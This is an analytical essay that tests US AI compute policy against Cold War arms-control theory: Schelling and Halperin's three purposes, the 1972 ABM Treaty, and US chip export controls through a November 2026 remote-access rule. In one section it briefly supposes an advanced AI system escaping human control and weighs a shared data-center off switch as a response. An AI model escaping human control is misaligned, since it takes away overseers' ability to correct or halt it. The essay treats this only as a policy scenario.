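# Cold War Definitions of Arms Control's Purposes Applied to AI Compute Policy

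## The three purposes of arms control and how to test a compute measure against them

In arms control, rival states restrain, adjust or exchange information about their military forces for their own security. Its modern theory dates from about 1960, when a group of American economists, scientists and political scientists began looking for ways to make nuclear deterrence less dangerous without waiting for nuclear weapons to be abolished. Two of them, the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, wrote *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which gave arms control three purposes: to make war less likely, to make it less destructive if it comes, and to lower the cost of being prepared for it.

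Compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and most of it comes from specialized chips in data centers. Governments already treat it as a strategic good. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes export controls (rules that require a government's permission to sell goods abroad) on hardware for competing countries and heavy public investment in domestic production. Such measures may help one country's companies or slow another's. The three purposes of arms control defined in 1961 can be used to judge whether they also make a war between the United States and China less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for.

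### The 1961 formulation

*Strategy and Arms Control* defines arms control as "all forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that are meant to make war less likely, to limit how far it spreads and how violent it becomes, and to lower the price, in money and in politics, of staying ready for it. The European Leadership Network's *What does cyber arms control look like?* (2020) quotes this definition to argue that arms control covers much more than binding treaties.

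Arms control requires cooperation with an enemy. A government that buries its own missiles in concrete may make war less likely, but this isn't arms control because the government is acting alone. Pooling radar among allies doesn't qualify either, because no enemy is involved in the cooperation.

Elsewhere in the book, Schelling and Halperin wrote that enemies share an interest in "the avoidance of a war that neither side wants", in making the arms competition cheaper and less risky, and in keeping any war as small and restrained as possible. Michael Krepon's *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) quotes this version as the most widely used definition in the field. It improves on the other version by counting the risks of an arms competition as well as its price, but it leaves out any war that one government wants and plans. That omission matters for compute because one side does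 want a preventive war, begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, so the other, broader wording is the better standard.

Other writers of the period made similar distinctions. Hedley Bull, whom Larsen (2002) quotes in *An Introduction to Arms Control*, defined arms control as "cooperation between antagonistic pairs of states in the military field", whether the interests behind it were theirs alone or more widely shared. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn accepted saving money as an objective but placed it lower on his list, as Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *On the Objectives of Arms Control* (2018). Bernard Brodie, another strategist, took nearly the opposite view in 1976. He thought arms control could do little about the probability of war and had most sympathy for saving money. In practice, according to Larsen, preventing war, and surprise nuclear attack in particular,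 came to overshadow the other objectives.

### Why enemies would cooperate

Schelling had worked out much of the reasoning a year before the book, in his essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), written for a special issue of *Daedalus*. He started from the fact that the United States and the Soviet Union could both lose, so a gain for one was not always a loss for the other. He named several shared interests: reducing the advantage of striking first, avoiding a war started by false alarm or loss of control, staying out of wars provoked by a third party, and saving money on programs that cancel each other out.

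None of this required trust. Schelling suspected that two governments would find it harder to reach an understanding if they pretended to trust each other, because the pretence would obscure where their interests met. He observed that ancient despots hated one another and still exchanged hostages. Even hardened cold warriors granted that the superpowers had some interests in common, but Schelling and Halperin located the common interest in military policy itself, where most people saw the sharpest conflict. The political scientist Robert Jervis later stressed how strong a claim this was in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*.

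The theory centered on the advantage of striking first. Suppose two countries that don't want war keep their missiles in the open, where a surprise attack could destroy most of them. In a crisis, each knows that it may lose its force unless it fires first. Once a government thinks war is probable, attacking becomes rational even if that government is peaceful, because it expects the enemy to attack if it doesn't. Its precautions look like preparations for an attack, so the other side takes precautions too, and both become more nervous. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Donald Brennan, a mathematician who wrote for the same *Daedalus* issue, *Arms Control* (1960), described the remedies that planners then favored, which were to move retaliatory weapons around, hide them in submarines, or put them under concrete so that enough would survive to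 make an attack pointless.

Jervis noted that this theory depends on how vulnerable the weapons are and how likely war seems, but omits how valuable each side expects continued peace to be. This omission matters more for a technology that might shift the balance of power over several years than it does for missiles. A government that expects to be far weaker in ten years may prefer to fight now, even if everyone's missiles are well protected.

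The emphasis on first strikes means that fewer weapons are not always better. Missile submarines are hard to find, need not fire quickly, and in Schelling's day carried warheads too inaccurate to threaten the other side's missiles. A country that built more of them could make both countries safer while its military budget went up. Schelling complained that officials still talked as though disarmament could only save money, when under the new thinking it might cost more. He wanted to leave open whether the two sides should negotiate for more arms, fewer arms or different ones. Larsen reports that many supporters of disarmament saw Schelling and Halperin as traitors to the cause. The three purposes can therefore conflict, and a measure that makes war less likely but costs more is still arms control.

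A related problem in the arms race was that neither side knew how many weapons the other had. In the *Daedalus* foreword, Jerome Wiesner, who directed an electronics laboratory at MIT and advised the president on science, wrote that each country was "running an arms race with itself", since neither would lag behind for long in any new weapon. Schelling asked what would happen if each side felt secure as long as the other had fewer than twice as many missiles. In that case, if each could count the other's missiles, both could stop at 100 against 100, or even 100 against 150, because neither would need more.

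The result changes when neither side can count the other's missiles. Suppose each side, to be safe, assumes the other may have two and a half times as many missiles as it really has. Starting from 100 each, one country must guard against 250 and builds to 125. The other must then guard against about 312 and builds to 156, so the first builds to 195. Each step adds a quarter, and there is no level at which both can stop. In general, if *r* is the ratio of inferiority that each side will tolerate and *k* is the factor by which it may have to overestimate its rival, the race has a stopping point when *k* is smaller than *r* but not when *k* is larger. Arms-race stability is the condition in which neither side feels pressed to build more because the other is building, and better information can produce it without any cut in weapons. Schelling warned that the calculations for real weapons are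 not this simple. He also recognized that the means of obtaining reliable information may reveal more than a government can accept, such as the location of targets.

### Restraint without a treaty

When Schelling wrote his essay, the United States and the Soviet Union had been refraining from nuclear tests for some time without a signed agreement, detailed terms, or inspection rights. Schelling still called this moratorium a genuine instance of arms control. Each side probably refrained because it expected the other to resume testing if it did, and the same expectation is the main reason countries keep to a signed treaty. Schelling admitted that the moratorium was tentative and conditional, but said a treaty might be too.

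When he looked for other cases, he found that patrolling bombers kept to certain lines and that neither side jammed the other's military communications. He concluded that some arms control begins when one government acts, makes its reasons visible, and continues only if the other responds in kind.

Unwritten restraints have to be simple. A halt to all tests was much more likely to last than a halt to tests above some yield or altitude, because two governments that are not talking openly are unlikely to settle on the same number. Many proposed compute limits are numerical thresholds, so they would probably need a written agreement and inspectors.

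Schelling acknowledged that his approach requires someone to judge whether a given weapon makes a crisis safer or more dangerous. Experts will disagree, and the answer may change, since a satellite that gives reassuring warning one year may help with targeting the next. Jervis raised the deeper problem that wars have different causes. Some start because frightened states misread each other, as many people believe happened in 1914, and others because nobody deterred an aggressor, as in 1939. Advice that suits the first kind of war, such as leaving the rival's forces secure, can be bad advice for the second. The theory of 1960 addresses the first kind well but offers little guidance on how to tell which kind one faces.

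### Compute as an object of control

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms (the procedures a computer uses to turn data into a trained model) and compute, as well as skilled people to work on all three. Sastry and colleagues compared how easily each can be controlled. One factor they considered was excludability, the ability to keep someone from using an input.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
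|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is easier to control than algorithms, mostly for physical reasons. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large building that uses so much power that it is hard to hide. A chip that one user is running at full capacity cannot serve another at the same time, whereas anyone who downloads an algorithm can copy it at almost no cost. The US government ran into this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Inspectors can also count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Few companies make them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer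 TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML built. NVIDIA had over 90 percent of the market for designing data center graphics processors, the main type of AI chip.

Chips, like warheads, can be counted, which helps arms control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* attributes part of the failure of cyber arms control to the lack of anything to count, because a state cannot tally hostile software that its developers can regenerate at will.

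The same chip can serve a hospital, a bank or a weapons laboratory, so even a full count of a country's chips doesn't show what they are being used for. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superhuman AI, draws on research into why arms control treaties fail. According to that research, the best candidates for arms control are technologies whose military versions look different from the civilian ones and which the rest of the economy does not depend on. With other technologies, an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets, and a state may prefer the arms race. AI meets neither condition well, and the paper concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. That seems right, but the argument is weaker against a measure that covers only the very largest clusters of chips, which are few and conspicuous, though inspectors would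 still need access to commercial property.

A given amount of compute also doesn't produce a fixed level of capability. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by using more compute when they run it, such as by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that this can, in some cases, take about as much compute as a small training run. It concludes from the recent literature that limits on training compute are still useful as a first screen but are not enough on their own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that monitors can currently tell training from ordinary use by the pattern of computation, but that the two patterns may converge. A count of chips is therefore more durable than a rule about training runs, but less targeted.

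The last difference concerns first strikes. A data center is not a retaliatory force, and an attack on one would leave the victim's nuclear missiles intact. The pressure to fire within minutes, which dominated thinking in 1960, therefore carries over only in part. The nearer danger comes from a factor that Jervis found missing from the early theory. A government that comes to believe its rival's chips will give the rival a lasting and decisive lead has a motive for preventive war, and that motive can grow over years without a crisis.

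For these reasons, compute may be better compared to the ingredients of weapons. Sastry and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which regulates precursor chemicals as well as finished agents, and to controls on nuclear materials. Like compute, precursors have innocent uses, but states control them because the finished product is much harder to trace.

### Four questions for a compute measure

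Others have applied the 1961 purposes outside the nuclear field. A National Academies study started from them when asking what an international regime on cyberattack could achieve. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) builds on Schelling's 1961 work and calls nuclear policy a satisfactory template for AI. That is too confident for compute, because chips are hard to divide into military and civilian. The purposes are easier to apply to compute than the nuclear treaties are, and they yield four questions to ask about a particular measure.

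1. **Reciprocity.** Does each side keep the restraint because the other does, whether under a treaty or by an unspoken understanding?
2. **Incentives for war.** Does the measure change what either side would gain by striking first in a crisis, or by starting a preventive war?
3. **Damage.** If war came anyway, would the measure limit its scope or help to end it?
4. **Cost.** Does it lower what both sides spend, taken together?

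The question about reciprocity comes from the definition of arms control, and the other three come from its purposes. The reciprocity question separates arms control from denial, which means keeping a rival from obtaining a technology without accepting any limit oneself. A measure that fails it may still be worthwhile. Schelling thought that a force built to wait out a crisis might be worth having even if the Soviets did not copy it, though it would be worth more if they did. Some scholars, such as Maurer in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), also count advantage, a favorable balance of power over a dangerous rival, among the purposes of arms control.

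A military program's effect on incentives for war depends as much on how it looks to the rival as on how it is engineered. Schelling gave the example of an American program to protect missiles and improve command systems that required a much larger defense budget. The program would reduce tension if Soviet leaders saw that the new force was slow to react, but increase it if they saw only the larger budget. A compute measure also has to be examined from the rival's point of view, because the stated intentions of the government that adopts it are weak evidence of how it will affect incentives for war.

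The question about damage is the hardest to apply because chips don't destroy anything themselves. Schelling's ideas for limiting damage went well beyond having fewer bombs. He wanted the two sides to prepare, in peacetime, ways to communicate during a war, spare cities for the sake of bargaining, and verify a surrender. A compute measure could similarly qualify if, for example, it kept people able to halt automated operations when a truce became possible.

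A measure that saves one side money but drives the other to spend more shifts the cost without reducing it. The formulation also includes political costs, which might reasonably cover secrecy at home and quarrels with allies.

The test moratorium of Schelling's day shows that a measure can clearly be arms control while its effect on the main purpose, reducing the incentive to strike first, remains uncertain. The moratorium was reciprocal and saved the expense of testing, but it had no direct effect on the damage a war would do with the weapons already in stock. Schelling could not tell how it affected the incentive to strike first. He wrote that the answer was "by no means obvious", since further tests might have produced safer retaliatory weapons or better ones for a surprise attack.

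### Strict and extended readings

The test also requires choosing whether the three purposes apply only to war between states (the strict reading) or also to catastrophes that AI itself might cause, such as an advanced system escaping human control (the extended reading). This choice affects the questions about incentives and damage most.

The strict reading is closer to the text. Schelling did list loss of control among the dangers that both superpowers wanted to avoid, but he meant a breakdown that leads to an unpremeditated war, so the strict reading would cover an AI failure that set off a war. The argument for extending it to other AI disasters is that two rivals who distrust each other still share an interest in avoiding a disaster neither wants. But almost any AI safety rule adopted by two governments would then qualify as arms control, and the test would no longer separate measures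 that keep the peace from measures that are valuable for other reasons. The safest course is to reach a verdict on the strict reading first and to state separately what the extended one would add.

A measure can do well on the extended reading and badly on the strict one. Suppose Washington and Beijing agree to fit every large data center with a remote off switch, so that someone could stop a runaway AI system within minutes. The agreement does well on the extended reading because it is reciprocal and would limit the damage from a loss of control. It may do badly on the strict reading. If both armed forces depend on those data centers, and either government thinks it could seize the other's switches, then whoever moves first in a crisis can shut down the enemy's machines. The agreement would then have created the kind of first-strike advantage that Schelling most wanted to reduce. Switches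 that only the owner could reach would remove much of that danger, but they would also give the other side much less assurance that the owner would ever use them.

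## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as a benchmark

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is a useful first test of the four questions because it has ended. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on May 26, 1972. It lasted thirty years and limited a technology in which some of Nixon's officials thought the United States had a lead worth exploiting.

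### What the treaty limited

An anti-ballistic missile system shoots down incoming nuclear missiles or their warheads. In 1972 such a system consisted of interceptor missiles, their launchers, and radars. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory with such systems or laying the groundwork for doing so. Each could defend two small areas, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area per country. The treaty also banned developing, testing, or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space, or on land vehicles.

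Radars were a harder problem, because a radar powerful enough to guide interceptors may also serve air defense or air traffic control. According to the State Department's letter submitting the treaty to the president (1972), negotiators rated a radar by multiplying its average power in watts by the area of its antenna in square meters. They barred electronically steered radars rated above three million, except for the few that the treaty allowed and those for purposes such as tracking objects in space. The rule resembles a compute threshold because it set a numerical limit on the capacity of a machine with both civilian and military uses. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be little help in defending the interior. Because large radars take years to build, these rules also lengthened the response window, the time a state has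 to act after a rival begins to break an agreement and before the breach becomes decisive.

Each side used its own satellites and other intelligence equipment to verify compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide anything from it. This was feasible because launchers and large radars, unlike chips, stand in the open. A joint commission dealt with doubts about compliance. Either country could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

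### The danger in a shield

The argument for leaving cities undefended is that a shield helps most when the country that has it strikes first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield that can stop 150. If its rival attacks first with everything it has, 850 warheads get through, and the shield makes almost no difference. If the country with the shield attacks first and destroys 800 of the rival's warheads on the ground, only 200 are left to retaliate, and the shield stops 150 of them. Fifty nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe, but in a crisis the shield makes attacking look less suicidal and gives the rival a reason to fire first. A shield around missile silos instead protects weapons needed for retaliation.

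Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under President Lyndon Johnson, was more concerned about the arms race. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he argued that the Soviet Union would have to answer an American system with more offensive weapons. The United States would then be no less likely to suffer a nuclear attack, and the damage would be about as great. He made the same argument in a public speech, reproduced in part in the University of Toronto's *18 September 1967*, and called this pattern the "action-reaction phenomenon". After heavy pressure from Congress, he announced in the same speech that the United States would build a limited system anyway.

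There was some evidence for his view. According to the National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, the American decision to develop missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, was largely a response to the Soviet defenses around Moscow. Eric Edelman, a former American diplomat, argues in a 2021 paper for CSBA, a Washington research institute, that this view is too mechanical, because bureaucratic politics and the habits of each armed service also drove the competition. Both may be right, since a rival's defenses can create a real need for a new missile and also help its supporters justify it.

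### How the treaty did on the four questions

The treaty was reciprocal. It required the United States to abandon a site already under construction in Montana and limited the Soviet Union to its existing system around Moscow. The Soviets violated it by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Edelman counts their willingness to correct this violation among the conditions for the major agreements at the end of the Cold War.

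The treaty also did well on cost. Brodie, who valued arms control mainly for saving money, called it a prime example of not wasting taxes on expensive weapons that did not work well. The closure of the only American site, at Grand Forks, North Dakota, supports him. The United States had shut it down by 1975 because it judged that a single site had little military value.

Michael Krepon, writing for Arms Control Wonk, agreed that this treaty saved money but thought it an exception. He wrote that governments usually spent heavily after signing, partly to win the Senate's consent and partly to exploit loopholes or counter the other side's use of them. Even in this case, the savings were on missile defenses, and it is much less certain that the 1972 accords as a whole reduced what the two countries spent. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) describes how the Nixon administration pressed ahead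 with studies for a new land-based missile, a submarine missile and a bomber, partly to win over conservatives and the Pentagon.

Brodie had little hope for the other two purposes, since he thought the probability of a superpower war was already "extremely low" and that only very small arsenals would make such a war less destructive. Krepon replied that the low probability was debatable, especially during a crisis, and that even an unlikely war could escalate out of control. In his view, deterrence could not keep the peace alone because it relies on threats, which are themselves dangerous. Limits on nuclear weapons also marked them as different from other arms, which made it easier to keep them out of battle. Krepon granted that governments tend to lose interest in arms control just when tension makes it most useful. Jervis saw much merit in Brodie's view, but added that arms control may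 have contributed to the stability that Brodie observed.

The historical record doesn't resolve this argument. Edelman, who is generally skeptical of arms control, finds it more plausible that the treaty made crises safer than that it slowed the arms race, and he notes that the crises of 1973 and 1983 passed without nuclear war. But the Cuban missile crisis, ten years before the treaty, also passed without one. It is safer to conclude only that, while the treaty held, neither government had a nationwide shield that might have made a first strike look survivable. That removed one incentive to attack, but others grew. Cameron reports that by 1985 Schelling still thought the 1972 accords had suited his idea of stability, but complained that later negotiators had argued over numbers while missiles became faster and more accurate. Those improvements could make a disarming attack more feasible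 even without a shield.

The treaty did worst at limiting the damage a war would cause. It deliberately left both populations exposed and set no limit on offensive weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *Myths About Missile Defense and the Arms Race*, an advocacy piece for missile defense, says the Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 2,000 deliverable strategic warheads in 1972 to 12,000 in 1990, and attributes the growth to the lack of American defenses. These figures cast doubt on the claim in the treaty's preamble that limiting defenses would help curb the race in offensive arms. But they don't show that the treaty caused the growth. The 1972 accords left both countries free to put more warheads on each missile, and a competition between missiles and defenses might have produced even more warheads.

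Krepon credits the limits on defenses with making it possible to cap the arsenals and later cut them deeply. The end of the treaty suggests that the connection was looser. The United States gave notice on December 13, 2001, and withdrew the following June, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Edelman points out that in 2002 Washington and Moscow quickly negotiated a treaty to reduce their arsenals to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads each, the largest numerical reduction in any nuclear agreement. Relations were still fairly good, which probably mattered more than whether defenses were legally limited. It also helped that the planned American system was small. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) describes today's version as a modest defense against limited attacks, and reports that the policy of keeping it modest still reflects the old worry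 about provoking large nuclear powers.

### Theories of war and the aims they lead to

Brodie and Krepon differed partly over how a war might start. Jervis argued that if arms control is mainly meant to prevent war, a theory of arms control requires a theory of what causes war. He thought most wars come from political conflicts, such as rival claims to territory or dominance. He found it hard to name a war that both sides, just after it began, would have preferred to call off and return to the status quo. Making weapons less vulnerable therefore addresses a rare cause of war, although Jervis thought the approach made more sense for nuclear war, which is so destructive that hardly anyone would start one without believing it inevitable. He also thought stability had a limit, because leaders who believed crises had become safe would feel freer to provoke them.

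The historian John Maurer took up Jervis's point in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. He argued that the aim people set for arms control depends on what they blame for war. Those who blame influence groups seek disarmament, those who blame weapons seek stability, and those who blame particular states seek advantage. These aims are competing ways to achieve one of the three purposes of 1961, making war less likely.

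People who blame influence groups mainly mean the arms industry and its allies in government. They argue that arms makers lobby for confrontation because it sells weapons, and that their influence makes violence seem normal to leaders and the public. Their remedy is disarmament, which would reduce arsenals and weaken the groups that profit from them. They expect this to take a long time, so they welcome partial agreements as steps toward it. Critics reply that quarrels between states may create arms industries, and that a country without weapons may be unable to deter an attack. Maurer finds the historical record mixed. Disarmament talks in the 1920s and 1930s did not prevent the Second World War, but supporters can argue that those talks never went far enough.

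People who blame weapons for war see stability as the purpose of arms control. If attacking is easier than defending, states have more to gain from war and more to fear from whatever their neighbors buy. On this view, arms control should restrict weapons that help an attacker and permit those that help a defender. Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels of offensive and defensive, because a submarine missile aimed at cities discourages attack while a missile shield may encourage it. Supporters of stability tend to think a weapon's character is fixed, so they want permanent agreements. The main objection is that weapons can't be sorted so neatly, or that governments don't think about them this way.

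If some states are more warlike than others, whether because of ideology, domestic trouble or rising power, peace depends on keeping the less warlike states stronger. Arms control should then favor those states, by limiting the dangerous state more tightly or by restricting the technologies in which it is ahead. Agreements are temporary and can be dropped when circumstances change. A rival may still sign because it misjudges the deal, because its leader needs a success at home, or because it expects the long run to favor its own side. Each side may also gain something different. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted six tons of battleships for every ten American tons, but the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan stronger near home.

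Scholars disagree about which kinds of states start wars, and about how much a military edge adds to deterrence once both sides have nuclear weapons. In practice, each government in a rivalry may also think it is the peaceful one, and if both insist on superiority, at most one can have it.

### How one treaty served different aims

Maurer's case study is the ABM Treaty. Johnson wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defenses but feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone, so he looked for an agreement with Moscow. Nixon came to office in 1969 promising superiority. His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, wanted a dozen missile defense sites because they expected American electronics and computing to produce a far better system than the Soviets could build. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who directed the Arms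 Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to ban missile defenses because they thought any such system would upset the nuclear balance.

Congress broke the deadlock. In August 1969 the Senate approved money for the first two sites only because the vice president cast the deciding vote. Laird and Packard concluded that they would not get twelve sites soon and began to favor a strict treaty that would limit the Soviets to the number Congress would fund. They now wanted much the same treaty as Smith and Rogers, though for the opposite reason. In April 1970 the United States proposed very low limits, and the Soviets accepted them in principle.

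The Pentagon then reconsidered, because it seemed that Congress might pay for more sites after all. Laird and Packard asked for four American bases to one Soviet base, and later for thousands of small interceptors beside American missile silos while the Soviets defended only Moscow. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equal numbers, and the treaty set equal numbers for both sides.

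The treaty gave Laird and Packard some of the advantage they wanted by letting the United States keep a working base, test components at agreed ranges and research more exotic defenses. Their side also insisted on the withdrawal clause, which the Soviet delegates and the American supporters of stability considered unnecessary. Maurer explains the compromise by the two groups' different time horizons, since supporters of stability got firm limits at once while those who wanted advantage got a pause in which American technology could mature.

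Maurer's claim that the treaty served all three aims is weakest on disarmament. Nixon's treaty did declare an intention to work toward nuclear disarmament, but by Maurer's account disarmament campaigners only took it up in the 1980s, when they saw limits on missile defenses as the basis for deep cuts in missiles. By the late 1990s, many of those who valued arms control for advantage thought missile defense technology was ready and no longer wanted the treaty. Russia refused the changes that President Bill Clinton proposed, and George W. Bush withdrew. Maurer suggests that withdrawal fulfilled what some of the treaty's first backers had intended. That may be true, but it came thirty years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

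### Advantage and reciprocity in compute policy

A compute measure can seek advantage and still count as arms control. Laird and Packard wanted superiority but helped to produce a reciprocal agreement, because the United States could hold the Soviet Union to a few interceptors only by accepting the same limit. A compute measure could similarly aim to protect an American lead and still be reciprocal, as long as the United States accepted a restraint that mattered to China.

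Good intentions don't qualify a measure as arms control either. A policy that limits only China is denial, even if the officials behind it believe it will prevent a war. They may be right if aggressive states cause wars, and the policy should get credit for that under the question about incentives for war. But a government that expects a rival to hold it down indefinitely has the motive for preventive war that Jervis described. The ABM Treaty gave Soviet leaders less reason to expect this because it bound both sides equally.

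In 1972, the Soviet Union was most worried about advanced American missile defenses, and the United States about the rapid growth in Soviet missiles. In the wider bargain that year, the United States therefore accepted limits on its defenses in return for a five-year freeze on Soviet missile launchers, at levels that left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land to the American 1,050. A compute agreement on this pattern would limit American computing power in return for Chinese restraint in something that worries the United States as much.

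## Denying China chips and remote computing, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep China from buying the most advanced AI chips and from making its own. It has accepted no limit on American computing in return, so this is a policy of denial. In November 2026, it also restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### Chips and the machines that make them

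The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, issued the first rule on October 7, 2022. It covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and certain equipment for making semiconductors, according to the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview with a former White House adviser, credits a small White House team with acting before most of the world saw what was coming in AI.

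Export controls on chips make it hard for Chinese companies to build leading data centers now. Controls on chipmaking equipment matter more in the long run because they will make it hard for Chinese factories to produce substitute chips for years. This is especially true of the controls on ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips.

The chip controls use performance thresholds, and NVIDIA soon designed chips to fall below them. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Washington research institute CSIS, counts about 790,000 of these modified chips, the A800 and H800, sold to China before new rules banned them in October 2023. NVIDIA then made another, the H20, for the Chinese market.

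In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted more chipmaking equipment and some high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. It also added foreign direct product rules, under which the United States claims authority to block sales to China of goods made abroad with American technology, even if the goods never pass through the United States.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, called the early controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips. But the controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a middleman in a third country passes it on, and stop a barred company from renting the same computing power. The paper points out that the controls provide none of these abilities.

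### The AI Diffusion rule and its withdrawal

The Biden administration's last response to this problem was the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which controlled chips almost everywhere and sorted countries into tiers. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, faced a near-total restriction, while a middle tier faced caps on how much computing power it could import (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). A cap prevents a country from importing many more chips than it needs and quietly passing on the rest.

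According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, one of the rule's main exceptions allowed small amounts of computing power to go to any country not under embargo. Another let approved companies from the United States and some partner countries build data centers around the world under a single authorization. The rule also put new controls on the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model.

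Chip companies and foreign governments, including allies in the middle tier, protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but did not outline the replacement. According to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies were then unsure which parts of the Bureau of Industry and Security's older guidance still held. In May 2026 the bureau issued guidance confirming an older requirement that sellers get a license to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even for use elsewhere.

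### The remote access rule of November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that needed a license to put NVIDIA's best chips in its own data center in Malaysia could therefore rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner without one.

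On November 16, 2026, the bureau released an interim final rule to stop this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a license to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides a large volume of computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including mainland China and Hong Kong. The bureau will decide on applications case by case.

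The requirement applies to any volume above 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An NVIDIA H200 scores about 16,000, so roughly 750 of them reach the threshold, compared with about 100,000 chips in the largest American training cluster that Harithas described. The rule therefore restricts much ordinary commercial computing as well as the training of the most advanced models.

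Several provisions deal with likely ways around the threshold. An operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several data centers that it runs as one system. A data center that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips needs a license at that point, and those that already had such customers have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also contains contestable assertions about the legal status of past rentals.

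Exporters now also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers diversion to China likely. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Washington may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion rule, which no administration had enforced.

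### Stated aims and the "second agenda"

The Bureau of Industry and Security has mostly justified these controls by what China's armed forces might do with the chips. It said that the 2022 and 2023 rules restricted China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". The November 2026 rule mentions weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

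The controls also deliberately affect civilian companies. The 2026 rule is meant to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, whoever their customers are. Several accounts of the controls' purpose describe it as gaining or keeping an advantage over China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes the purpose as constraining both military and commercial systems. Harithas sees the controls as half of a strategy to widen the gap in computing power, with American industrial policy as the other half. Even when the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its licensing policy for some chip sales to China in January 2026, it cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the remote access rule because it would "help protect America's lead in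 the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

In May 2023, The Japan Times reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Council had "a second agenda: arms control". The theory was that China's armed forces might slow their work on AI weapons if they couldn't get the chips, which would give the White House and the rest of the world time to work out rules for AI in sensors, missiles and cyberweapons before such weapons became common.

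The report is plausible. At least one official who worked on chip policy in the Biden White House had earlier negotiated with Russia on nuclear arms. The official, a Mr. McGuire, confirmed this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. But people with that background could also support the controls simply to keep China behind. If the main goal had been to gain time for rules, Washington would probably have told Beijing which rules it wanted and how the controls might change once both sides accepted them. The bureau justified the 2026 rule by citing threats to the United States and evasion of earlier controls.

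The theory also depends on China's armed forces being short of chips. That seems doubtful, because a military project may need far fewer chips than a leading commercial laboratory, and Beijing can give its armed forces priority for the chips Huawei makes in China. A shortage would probably hurt Chinese AI companies first. It might still slow the armed forces if they rely on models those companies train.

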